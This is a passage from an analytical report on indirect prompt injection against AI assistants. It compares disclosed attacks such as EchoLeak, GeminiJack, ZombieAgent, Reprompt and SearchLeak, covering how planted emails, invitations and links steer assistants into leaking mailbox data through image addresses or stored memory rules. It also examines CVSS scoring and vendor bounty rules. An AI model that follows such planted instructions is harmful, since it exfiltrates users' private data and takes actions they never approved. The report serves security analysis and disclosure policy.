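- Nothing: the attack runs without any action by the victim.
- Ordinary use: the victim makes a common request, such as asking for today's meetings, and almost any request of that kind will do.
- Matching query: the victim asks something that happens to make the assistant retrieve the planted text.
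- Chosen link or file: the victim opens a link, or gives the assistant a file, that the attacker prepared.
- Approval: the victim agrees to a particular action, such as sending a message.

Some attacks require the victim to take two actions. In the Slack AI attack, the developer had to ask for his API key and then click the link that contained it.

Version 3.1 of CVSS, the severity formula, rates user interaction as "required" if someone other than the attacker must take part for the attack to succeed, and "none" otherwise. Version 4.0, published in 2023, splits "required" into "passive" and "active". Interaction is passive if it is limited and involuntary, as when someone visits a website where an attacker has planted malicious content. It is active if the user does something specific and deliberate, such as dismissing a security warning.

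Version 3.1 fits the scale badly because it counts both asking about today's meetings and approving a bank transfer as required interaction, unless the scorer decides that the question doesn't count at all. Version 4.0 separates the two, since the question looks passive and the approval is active. However, it rates an attack that works after any question the same as one that works only after a question about, say, staff leave, because the victim types a question in both cases. The second attack is less likely to work, and a scorer could try to record that difference under attack complexity, a separate part of the formula.

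### Attacks that need a question

Ravia calls the EchoLeak attack zero-click because the employee never has to open the attacker's email. But she does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. This is consistent with Ravia's claim, which is only that the attack doesn't rely on "specific user behavior". Reddy and Gujral later made the stronger claim that it worked "with no user interaction".

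GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, works in much the same way. Noma Security, which also found ForcedLeak, planted instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document for Gemini to search the company's mail and files for something valuable and put the results in an image's address. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Noma calls the attack zero-click because a routine search by the victim triggers it, although the search has to be relevant to the planted content. Paganini's (2025) *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* repeat the label in their headlines.

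Noma's Sasi Levi makes a better comparison in Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025), likening the planted text to a mine that anyone searching across many documents is likely to trip. The attacker chooses where to plant the text, but not who triggers it or when.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several attacks on ChatGPT accounts connected to services such as Gmail. In the attack it labels zero-click, the attacker sends an email, which ChatGPT reads when the user asks for any task involving Gmail. The "one-click" version requires the user to share the attacker's file with ChatGPT. Radware's technical post says the email attack needs no action "beyond normal conversation with ChatGPT". Its press release, which appears in KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*, says attackers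 could take data "without user interaction". As with EchoLeak, a later summary omitted the qualification given in the first technical account.

OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address that someone gave it, so Radware prepared a separate address for each character for the ZombieAgent email, as Tenable had done with Bing. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so nothing had to load in the user's browser. Radware told BugCrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, that an improved version had a 100% success rate, though its post does not give the number of trials. BugCrowd reproduced the attack, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, eleven weeks after the first report.

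### Half a click

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) call their attacks on Google's Gemini assistants "1/2-click", between zero-click and one-click. They mostly put instructions in the title of a meeting invitation, and the victim then asked Gemini about upcoming events. They concede that asking could count as one click, but argue that it is effectively none because people check their meetings or email several times a day.

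Many of the demonstrations needed a second message from the victim. Gemini's main model passes tasks to specialised agents, and the calendar agent cannot start the smart-home agent directly. The invitation therefore caused the calendar agent to pass the main model an instruction to act the next time the user said something like "thank you". In the tests, a reply like this led Gemini to switch on a boiler, open the windows or stream video of the user over Zoom.

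The invitation also has to reach the calendar. Google lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and add that some likely attackers, such as a spouse or a boss, are already known senders. These are good reasons to think the attack is practical against some people, but the settings still limit what a stranger can do.

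Google's statement in the paper called the techniques "theoretical", which is the closest any vendor in these cases came to disputing the findings. That description fits some of the fourteen scenarios, such as the self-spreading worm, which the paper describes as something attackers could build, and the disinformation scenario, for which it relies on an earlier blog post. But the attacks involving the boiler, the windows and the Zoom call were not theoretical, because the researchers filmed them on working Google products using their own accounts. Google also treated the report as a high priority and deployed new defences before publication.

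### One click and no question

Two attacks on Microsoft's assistants require the victim to click but not to type a question. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a link to Copilot Personal, the consumer version, with a prompt inside the web address. Copilot ran the prompt in the victim's logged-in session as soon as the page opened. A safeguard removed private data from the first web request but not from later ones, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send more instructions even after the victim had closed the chat.

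Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) applies the same trick to Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search page. The flaw is CVE-2026-42824, the information leak that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated. The prompt in the link told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in an image address. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only once the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of allowed domains, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. A subject line alone can be valuable because many services put login codes there.

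Varonis says that Reprompt is "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because it requires no prompts from the user. Varonis thus counts the user's prompt as a requirement, while EchoLeak's discloser leaves it out of the "zero-click" label. EchoLeak's email would do nothing in the mailbox of someone who never asks Copilot anything, but that person could still trigger Reprompt by opening a malicious link.

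| Attack | Discloser's label | What the victim does | Level | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Zero-click | Asks a question that retrieves the email | Matching query | Microsoft fixed it and issued a CVE |
| GeminiJack | Zero-click | Runs a search that retrieves the planted text | Matching query | Google fixed it by November 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (email) | Zero-click | Asks for a task involving Gmail | Ordinary use | OpenAI fixed it in December 2025 |
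| ZombieAgent (file) | One-click | Gives ChatGPT the attacker's file | Chosen file | OpenAI fixed it in December 2025 |
| "Invitation Is All You Need" | Half-click | Asks about meetings or email, and often says thanks | Ordinary use | Google called it "theoretical" and added defences |
| Reprompt | Single-click | Opens a link | Chosen link | Microsoft patched it |
| SearchLeak | One-click | Opens a link | Chosen link | Microsoft patched it and rated it critical |

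### Retrieval as a hidden condition

An assistant can't read a whole mailbox for every question, so it first selects a few passages. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map where passages with similar meanings are close together. The assistant converts the question in the same way and fetches the closest passages. An attacker can choose the position of the planted text but can't choose the question the user asks.

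Ravia explains EchoLeak with this model, though he did not know exactly how Copilot selects passages. An email about one topic occupies one position, so Copilot will retrieve it only for questions close to that topic. He says that even if the attacker studies the target to guess likely questions, the result is a "relatively poor retrieval rate". The attacker can improve the odds by sending many emails, or one long email that the system divides into chunks with separate positions.

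Aim Labs first considered spreading out the embeddings of copies of the same text by changing characters, for example writing 5 for s. A language model can still read the altered text. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher than that with each other. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not predict the copies' embeddings. It relied on the sections about office topics instead. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he does not say for what share of questions.

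That share would also depend on the mailbox. A planted email about staff leave may be the best match in a test account with few messages, but in a real company it competes with the actual leave policy and years of emails about it. Calendars are easier for the attacker because an assistant asked about this week's events selects them by date, and the attacker sets the date of the meeting.

### Multiplying the steps

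An invented example shows how much retrieval matters. An attacker sends one email to an employee. The chance that it arrives in her mailbox is 80%, and the chance that any one question retrieves it is 2%. If the assistant retrieves it, the chance that the model complies is 50%. If the model complies, the chance that the data gets out is 90%. For a single question, the chance of a leak is

0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0072

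or about 0.7%.

If she asks 50 unrelated questions in a month, the chance that at least one retrieves the email is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and the chance of a leak rises to 0.8 × 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 23%. This assumes that whether the model complies and whether the data gets out are each decided once per email. If both were decided again at every retrieval, the chance of a leak would be about 29%.

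| Use of the assistant | Chance of retrieval | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 2% | 0.7% |
| Two questions in a month | 4% | 1.4% |
| 50 questions in a month | 64% | 23% |
| 50 questions, with a longer email that raises retrieval to 10% per question | 99% | 36% |

A one-click attack with the same odds of delivery, compliance and exit, and a 10% chance that the victim opens the link, would succeed 3.6% of the time. The zero-click attack is far more likely than the one-click attack to work on someone who uses the assistant every day, but less likely to work on someone who asks it two questions a month.

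### Whether ordinary use should count

The disclosers' best argument is that a victim can refuse to open a strange link but can't stop asking questions without giving up the product. Ravia writes that, to his knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, and he contrasts it with earlier attacks in which the user had to point a chatbot at a malicious page. Radware labels attacks on the same principle. Asking ChatGPT to check Gmail doesn't count as a click, but giving it the attacker's file does, because the user is then acting on something the attacker supplied.

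The objection to "zero-click" is that readers take it to mean the attack works on everyone who receives the message. The label omits the calendar setting, the matching question and the polite reply, any of which can fail. A security team that reads only the headline could prioritize EchoLeak over a one-click attack that succeeds more often against its own staff.

Likelihood scores can leave out the same conditions. Nassi and colleagues rate six factors from 0 to 3 and take the average. By their descriptions, the invitation attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction, for an average of 2.5, or "very likely". Their phishing scenario scores 0 for interaction, because the victim has to type in private details, yet it still averages about 2.2, or "likely". Averaging lets a high equipment score offset a low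 interaction score, but the attack fails if the victim doesn't take part, so multiplying the factors is a better model.

The disclosers are right that a careful user could not have avoided the attack, though it would rarely work, as their critics say. Even a low success rate puts a large company at risk. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same invitation to more people takes almost no effort. With the invented figures above, an attacker who emailed 1,000 employees could expect about seven leaks if each employee asked one question.

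### Triggers that remove the victim's step

Suppose the employee sets up an agent that summarises all new email at seven every morning. Nobody has to ask a question, and retrieval is certain because the agent reads every new message. With the other invented figures unchanged, the chance of a leak on the first morning is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. The new product feature has changed what the same email requires of the victim from "matching query" to "nothing". However, the attacker may need a different way to get the data out, because an image in the summary loads only when someone displays it. An attack on an unattended agent therefore works best with requests that come from the vendor's server, as in ZombieAgent.

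Researchers have already demonstrated such attacks on build servers. The "Comment and Control" attacks did not require a maintainer to be present, so the zero-click label fits them better than it fits EchoLeak.

Radware came close to the same result in ChatGPT using its long-term memory. The user shares a malicious file once, and the file makes ChatGPT store a rule that whenever the user sends a message, it should first read an email with a certain subject line and follow the instructions in it. Any later message then triggers the leak, and its topic no longer matters because the rule names the email to fetch. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and Gmail second.

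Another version automated delivery. The email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same email to each address. Every new recipient still had to ask ChatGPT to do a task involving Gmail before the attack could spread further.

Vendors can also make an attack require another step from the victim. Google's defences against the invitation attack included more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, which raises the attack to the "approval" level. These requests work only if someone is there to answer them. An agent running unattended at seven in the morning has to postpone the action, refuse it or go ahead without asking.

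## What vendor reward programs accept and pay for

Payment also depends on how much the victim has to do. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" among those that typically earn nothing. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws until October 2025, allowed the company to pay less for an attack that needed unusual interaction.

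The rules of vendor reward programs influence which exploits researchers look for and which ones the public sees. Each program covers only certain products and harms. Researchers can still study flaws outside that scope, but usually without pay. Eligibility rules determine who may take part and what proof they must supply, and higher rewards encourage researchers to look for particular harms. Publication terms can delay a write-up until the vendor has had time to respond.

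### The policies of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how AI vendors handled vulnerability reports up to August 2025. The researchers took 264 companies from nine AI product categories compiled by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' own websites for their policies. They found 168 policies, some of which were only a contact address. Only 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

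The team split the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages. Two team members independently coded 100 random passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then coded the rest. The team sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain the rules, 29 that add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy, 8 that send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel |
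| Silent | 115 | 66 whose policies do not mention AI, 49 that use a bounty platform whose own forms include AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no disclosure channel, 7 that refuse AI reports |

The name "restrictive" is misleading, because 93% of the vendors in that group have just not published an address for reports. Piao and colleagues accept that they may have missed some channels, but expect that researchers would have the same trouble finding them. Few vendors refuse AI reports outright, and those refusals may not last. The bank Nubank called its exclusion of language model applications temporary. A vendor may also act on AI flaws without mentioning them in its policy, as Cursor did by patching a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The profile counts conflict slightly with the figure of 48, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up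 to 53 whose policies mention AI.

Vendors accept a flaw more readily when the policy describes the damage it does. Unauthorised data access was in scope in all nine mentions, and authorisation failures were in scope in all eight. Prompt injection was in scope in ten mentions and out of scope in four, while jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) was in scope in three and out of scope in eight. An email that makes an assistant leak a mailbox is both a prompt injection and unauthorised data access, so a researcher has good reason to report it as unauthorised data access. A later search of bounty records for "prompt injection" could then miss it. The study also does not separate direct from indirect injection, so the ten in-scope mentions don't show that ten vendors would pay for an attack that uses instructions hidden in a document.

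Piao and colleagues found that seven companies updated their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty did in 2024, so many early exploits reached vendors that had not yet decided whether to accept them. The study dates the first policy on prompt injection, from the software company Asana, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are doubtful because Willison did not name the attack until September 2022. If the policy is misdated, vendors responded to prompt injection more slowly than the study suggests.

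### Google's dedicated program

In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws from its Abuse program to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) said in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that a single set of rules would clarify which issues were in scope.

Google's award depends on what the attack does and which product it affects. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search, the Gemini apps or the core Workspace applications. The same attack earns up to $15,000 in a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules. Leaking sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in Google's other products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise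 a payment to $30,000.

Rewards for other harms are much lower. The news aggregator Particle News reports a limit of $5,000 for enabling phishing, stealing a model or manipulating context, which means persistently altering the victim's AI environment. Planting a false memory could therefore earn a quarter as much as an injection that unlocks a door, which Google gives as an example of a qualifying attack. A researcher who has poisoned an assistant's memory has a financial reason to keep working until the memory makes the assistant take an action.

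News reports disagree about whether Google's program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar lists it among the flaws covered. heise reports that the program accepts injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. In the passage TechRadar quotes, Google asks people to report jailbreaks and alignment issues through the feedback buttons in its products but does not mention prompt injection.

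Google most likely decides eligibility by the harm an attack causes, and SecurityWeek's wording is probably too broad. A direct injection that only changes the attacker's own conversation is almost certainly excluded. Under its earlier rules, Google explicitly excluded such cases and accepted reports of extracting a hidden prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. A direct injection that exposed another customer's data would probably qualify as a data leak, because it would harm someone other than the attacker.

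### The rules at four other vendors

Microsoft's consumer Copilot program also normally pays nothing for injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the vendors with an unpaid channel for AI issues, but OpenAI has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for injections by third parties against its agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes that the program accepts issues that fall short of a security vulnerability, and that staff may move reports between it and the existing security program. Counting the reports in only one of the programs could therefore miss injections.

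The table compares these rules with what is known of Anthropic's and GitHub's. The details of those two policies come from Piao and colleagues and may have changed since August 2025. OpenAI's maximum reward comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a repost of the SecurityWeek story. Dashes mark unconfirmed terms.

| | Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | OpenAI (safety program) | Anthropic | GitHub |
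|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Accepted if it affects someone other than the attacker | Accepted against agents, including its browser and ChatGPT Agent | Reportedly paid for "Comment and Control" in 2026 | Reportedly paid for "Comment and Control" in 2026 |
| Required impact | At least moderate severity | A harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive information | — | — |
| Reproducibility | On the latest, fully patched version | At least 50% of the time | — | — |
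| Exclusions | Leaks of the system prompt, hallucinated code execution, known flaws | Misinformation, under its 2025 policy | Declined a report about code that runs after the user trusts a project | Some issues it accepts as low-risk trade-offs |
| Maximum payment | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | $7,500 | — | — |
| Disclosure terms | Coordinated with Microsoft | — | — | — |

Piao and colleagues list GitHub among the vendors that offer no reward for AI issues, but GitHub reportedly paid for "Comment and Control", the attacks on agents in build pipelines. GitHub may have changed its rules in the meantime, or it may have treated leaked credentials as an ordinary security flaw.

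Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for code injection, $12,000 for information disclosure and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", or interference with a model's answers. If a report qualifies in several categories, the researcher gets the highest single award. Someone who can steer Copilot therefore has a strong incentive to look for a way to run code. An earlier version of the program offered up to $30,000 for inference manipulation.

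Eligibility rules can limit who earns bounties for a whole group of surfaces, such as the emails, chats and files that Microsoft 365 Copilot reads. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty program for that product that was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Outsiders could still report flaws and might receive an award under the company's standard policy, but Microsoft published no award amounts for them. Microsoft has also offered a temporary bonus for a live event, covering a list of flaws that includes prompt injection. A burst of reports after such an event would be due more to the bonus and the invitations than to any change in the product.

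Microsoft may also refuse to pay for patterns "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". If researchers found the same weakness in email, documents and chat, Microsoft might start work on a general defence and stop paying for new examples. The number of paid reports would then fall even though the weakness was still exploitable.

Vendors also restrict how researchers may test. Microsoft forbids phishing and other social engineering against real people, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that any account used as a victim must be a test account the researcher owns. Because of these sensible restrictions, a bounty report can show that a malicious link works once someone clicks it, but not how many people would click.

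Publication terms mainly affect when a flaw becomes public. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that, to receive a reward, finders must give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish, but that Google does not try to control what they publish. An accepted flaw may therefore appear in public months after the report. Piao and colleagues found ten vendors with private programs, where only invited researchers can see the scope.

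### Two equally exploitable surfaces

Scope alone can make one surface look more dangerous than another. In an invented example, an assistant reads calendar entries and product reviews. Hostile text steers the model equally often in both, and a researcher who spends a month on either surface has a one in three chance of finding a working attack. The assistant can unlock the user's front door after reading a calendar entry, but can only write a summary after reading reviews. The vendor pays up to $20,000 for an attack that unlocks the door and nothing for a false summary, which it treats as a content issue.

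In the first month, 60 researchers who don't yet know the rules split evenly between calendars and reviews, and ten in each group find an attack. The vendor pays for the ten calendar attacks and rejects the ten review attacks. In the second month, 54 researchers work on calendars and six on reviews, so they find 18 more calendar attacks and two more review attacks. All the attacks are different, and three quarters of the paid ones and a quarter of the rejected ones appear in public write-ups.

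| | Calendar entries | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-months spent | 84 | 36 |
| Working attacks found | 28 | 12 |
| Attacks paid for | 28 | 0 |
| Attacks published | 21 | 3 |

The public record has seven times as many calendar attacks, although the success rate is one in three for both surfaces.

The gap depends partly on the assumption that researchers rarely publish rejected findings. Some do publish them, as PromptArmor did after Slack called its evidence insufficient. If researchers published all twelve review attacks, the ratio would fall to 21 to 12, but there would still be more calendar attacks because more people had worked on calendars.

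The vendor is right to care more about the door, because an attack there does more harm. If the vendor later lets the assistant order products after reading reviews, the same hostile text could make it spend the user's money, which probably qualifies as a change to the victim's account. Researchers would then move to reviews and the number of reports would rise, even though the model would be no easier to steer than before.

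### Why payment totals don't give counts

Kotsovinos and Flynn report that Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues by October 2025. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* counts that total from 2023, when Google's bounties first included AI. The average payment varies too much to estimate the number of flaws from the total. Google (2025) gives figures for the first year of AI bounties and for a live hacking event on language model products, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives figures for an event in Tokyo in April 2025.

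| Source of reports | Reports received | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of AI bounties | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| Live event on language model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| Tokyo live event, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |

On average, a report at the Tokyo event earned about fifteen times as much as one in the first year. These averages include reports that earned nothing, so they are not typical payouts. Invited experts probably submit fewer weak reports than the general public.

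The totals are hard to reconcile. The three sums in the table come to at least $542,000, more than the $430,000 reported six months after the Tokyo event. Google may have left some event payments out of the lower figure. Reports on 2025 as a whole also disagree. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* says Google paid over $890,000 through the AI program that year. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* says the new program paid $350,000 and all AI-related payments totaled $890,000.

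TechRadar's version adds up if its total goes back to 2023, because $542,000 plus $350,000 is $892,000. The match could be a coincidence, since it would mean that no money was paid for ordinary reports between the end of the first year and the launch of the new program. Both articles appeared in 2026, but their figures cover payments up to the end of 2025.

Even an undisputed total would not be enough to work out the number of reports or the surfaces involved. $890,000 corresponds to about 2,400 reports at the first-year average, but about 160 at the Tokyo average. Similarly, $60,000 could be three attacks that changed accounts through calendar entries, at $20,000 each, or four that leaked data through email, at $15,000 each. It could also include no prompt injection, because the AI program pays for model theft and other flaws too.

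A breakdown by Google's categories would help only a little in comparing surfaces, because an attack through an email and one through a shared document fall into the same category and can earn the same award if both leak a mailbox. Under the earlier rules, Google could also treat one report as several bugs, or pay a single reward for several closely related reports. A researcher would need the entry point and outcome of every report, including rejected ones, to compare surfaces.

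Reward rules also change for reasons unrelated to a product's safety. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reports that Google cut its payments for Chrome flaws and raised them for Android in the spring of 2026, as AI tools made some bugs easier to find. A fall in total Chrome payments since then could mean fewer flaws, lower rewards per flaw, or both.

### The vendors' case for narrow scope

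One practical reason vendors refuse some AI reports is that duplicates are hard to identify. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, which works when two reports identify the same faulty line of code. But two differently worded jailbreaks might exploit the same weakness or different ones, and staff have no clear rule for telling which. Google adds that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. If it paid for each wording, researchers could keep producing new ones without making the product any safer.

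Reported attacks are also difficult to reproduce. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and a fine-tuning update can make a flaw disappear and later return. Google says that even a good report with a video is sometimes not enough to reproduce an attack. When an attack fails in testing, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

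OpenAI's 50% threshold keeps the number of attempts staff need to reproduce an attack manageable. If an attack works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, staff need 299 attempts for a 95% chance. But the threshold also excludes an injection that works 10% of the time, which would still be useful to a criminal who can send it to many people. Such attacks may be common in practice but missing from the bounty record.

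Google's results give some reason to doubt that AI reports are unusually poor. About one in six led a product team to make changes, similar to the rate across its other reward programs. However, the program excluded jailbreaks, so this rate is weak evidence of what would happen if Google accepted them.

The remaining argument is that some flaws have no discrete fix. Piao and colleagues quote an OpenAI policy that said model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and a Google statement that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". They conclude that vendors are shipping products they know they can never fix, or at least not directly.

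That conclusion goes too far for Google. The sentence comes from a general definition in the Abuse program's rules. The definition is not specifically about language models, and its examples are fake reviews on Google Maps and an app that allows unlimited contact lookups. Google was explaining why it would not simply switch off a useful feature, and it goes on to say that such features need protections against exploitation at scale.

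The argument about fixes is strongest for jailbreaks and weakest for indirect injections that cause a specific harm. A vendor that pays for a report demonstrating data theft learns of a flaw its engineers can act on, such as the gap in Copilot's link filter that EchoLeak exposed. A researcher who shows only that a new surface can steer the model has found an equally real weakness, but may not be paid until someone connects that surface to a harmful action.

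## How vendors score severity

A report that falls within a program's scope still needs a severity rating. In its early 2026 bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft paid only for flaws it rated Critical or Important. Microsoft bases those ratings on its own guide for AI flaws, but it also publishes CVSS scores, which can rank the same flaws in the opposite order.

### What goes into a CVSS score

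FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes the version 3.1 formula that Microsoft used for EchoLeak. The scorer, usually the vendor, chooses a value for each of the formula's eight inputs, assuming the reasonable worst case. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical.

| Input | Choices | Difficulty with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
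| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | An email counts as a network attack, but a poisoned file that the victim must open can count as local |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | The model may follow a text on one attempt and ignore it on the next |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | The answer changes with the surface: none for an email, usually low for a company's chat |
| User interaction | None, required | The victim may only have to ask a routine question |
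| Scope (whether harm crosses into a separately controlled system) | Unchanged, changed | The assistant and the mailbox it reads may or may not count as one system |
| Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability (three inputs) | None, low, high | The damage depends on what the customer has connected |

Attack complexity is the hardest input to set. It is low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. An injection that works one time in three fits both descriptions, because the attacker can't control whether the model complies but can send ten emails. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) resolves part of this by excluding the number of attempts from complexity. It adds an input called attack requirements for conditions that may force an attacker to try several times. Neither version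 has an input for the success rate, so an attack that works 30% of the time can get the same score as one that works 90%.

For connected tools, FIRST tells scorers to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, but they don't always do so. *CWE-1427*, a page on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today, describes a flaw in the desktop assistant OpenHuman that works only if the user has connected a hostile MCP server, which the scorer counted as user interaction. CVE-2026-18733, a flaw in Amazon's agent toolkit, works only if the agent has a shell tool, which the scorer counted as an attack requirement.

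### One flaw, two scores

Suppose a company's assistant reads support tickets. Hidden text in a ticket makes it search an employee's mailbox and put what it finds in an image address. The attack works about one time in three, after the employee asks for a summary of open tickets. Two scorers agree that it is a network attack, that it needs no privileges, and that it has a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. They disagree about three inputs:

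- The first scorer chooses low complexity, because the attacker can keep filing tickets. She chooses no user interaction, because the employee is only doing her job, and changed scope, because the mail system has its own access controls.
- The second scorer chooses high complexity, because the attacker can't control the model. He chooses required interaction, because nothing happens until the employee asks, and unchanged scope, because one company login governs both systems.

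The official calculator, described in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, adds an exploitability figure to an impact figure and rounds up to one decimal place. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by a weight for each of the first four inputs:

First scorer: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Second scorer: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

A high impact on confidentiality alone has a weight of 0.56. With unchanged scope, the impact figure is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. With changed scope, it is 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) = 3.99, minus a correction too small to matter here, and the calculator also multiplies the final sum by 1.08.

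First scorer: 1.08 × (3.89 + 3.99) = 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6 (High)

Second scorer: 1.62 + 3.60 = 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3 (Medium)

Changing the first scorer's inputs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Inputs | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer's choices | 8.6 | High |
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 | High |
| Scope unchanged, interaction required | 6.5 | Medium |
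| Scope unchanged, interaction required, complexity high | 5.3 | Medium |

The decision about whether a routine question counts as interaction moves the flaw from High to Medium.

A customer can adjust either score with CVSS's environmental metrics. If a company never connected the mailbox and its assistant has no access to other sensitive data, the company can set the confidentiality impact to none, which lowers the score to zero. Public databases normally show only the unadjusted score.

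### Published scores for EchoLeak and CVE-2025-53773

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (Critical), while NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it at 7.5 (High). The GCVE record lists both sets of inputs, which agree on six of the eight. They differ on scope, which Microsoft marked as changed and NVD as unchanged, and on integrity impact, which Microsoft rated low and NVD rated none. Either difference alone would have left the flaw at High, since changing only the scope raises NVD's score to 8.6 and changing only the integrity impact raises it to 8.2. The record doesn't explain these choices, but Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's answer as a loss of integrity.

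Microsoft and NVD both scored the attack as requiring no user interaction, although an employee has to ask Copilot something before it can work. If they had counted that question as interaction, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5, which is Medium.

The severity score a security team sees for EchoLeak depends on where it looks. Spain's INCIBE lists 9.3, while Intruder's tracker lists 7.5. Such disagreements are common. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) reports that NVD's values matched 263 of the 320 that Microsoft had entered for 40 flaws, or 82.2%. For EchoLeak, 75% of the values matched.

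Microsoft scored CVE-2025-53773, the GitHub Copilot flaw that let injected text switch off approval prompts, 7.8, or High, according to the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). NVD had added no score of its own in the copy of its entry that GCVE (2025) held in June 2026. However, Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues (2025) give the flaw 9.6 in the abstract of *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems*, a review that was not peer-reviewed. They also give 9.6 for CamoLeak, another GitHub flaw, so they may have attached one flaw's score to the other.

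A score of 9.6 is plausible for the Copilot flaw, because Microsoft's inputs produce it if the attack vector is network instead of local and the scope is "changed." Microsoft presumably chose "local" because it also covers a remote attacker who needs someone else to open a malicious file. But FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the inputs too, and the abstract contains only the number, so 7.8 is the better score for researchers to use.

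### Microsoft's guide for AI flaws

Microsoft announced its severity guide for AI systems in August 2023. The aim, according to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), was to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing impact. For prompt injection, the guide published by Microsoft asks mainly what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to act:

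- Critical: the attacker steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction.
- Important: the attacker does the same, but the victim has to click or otherwise take part.
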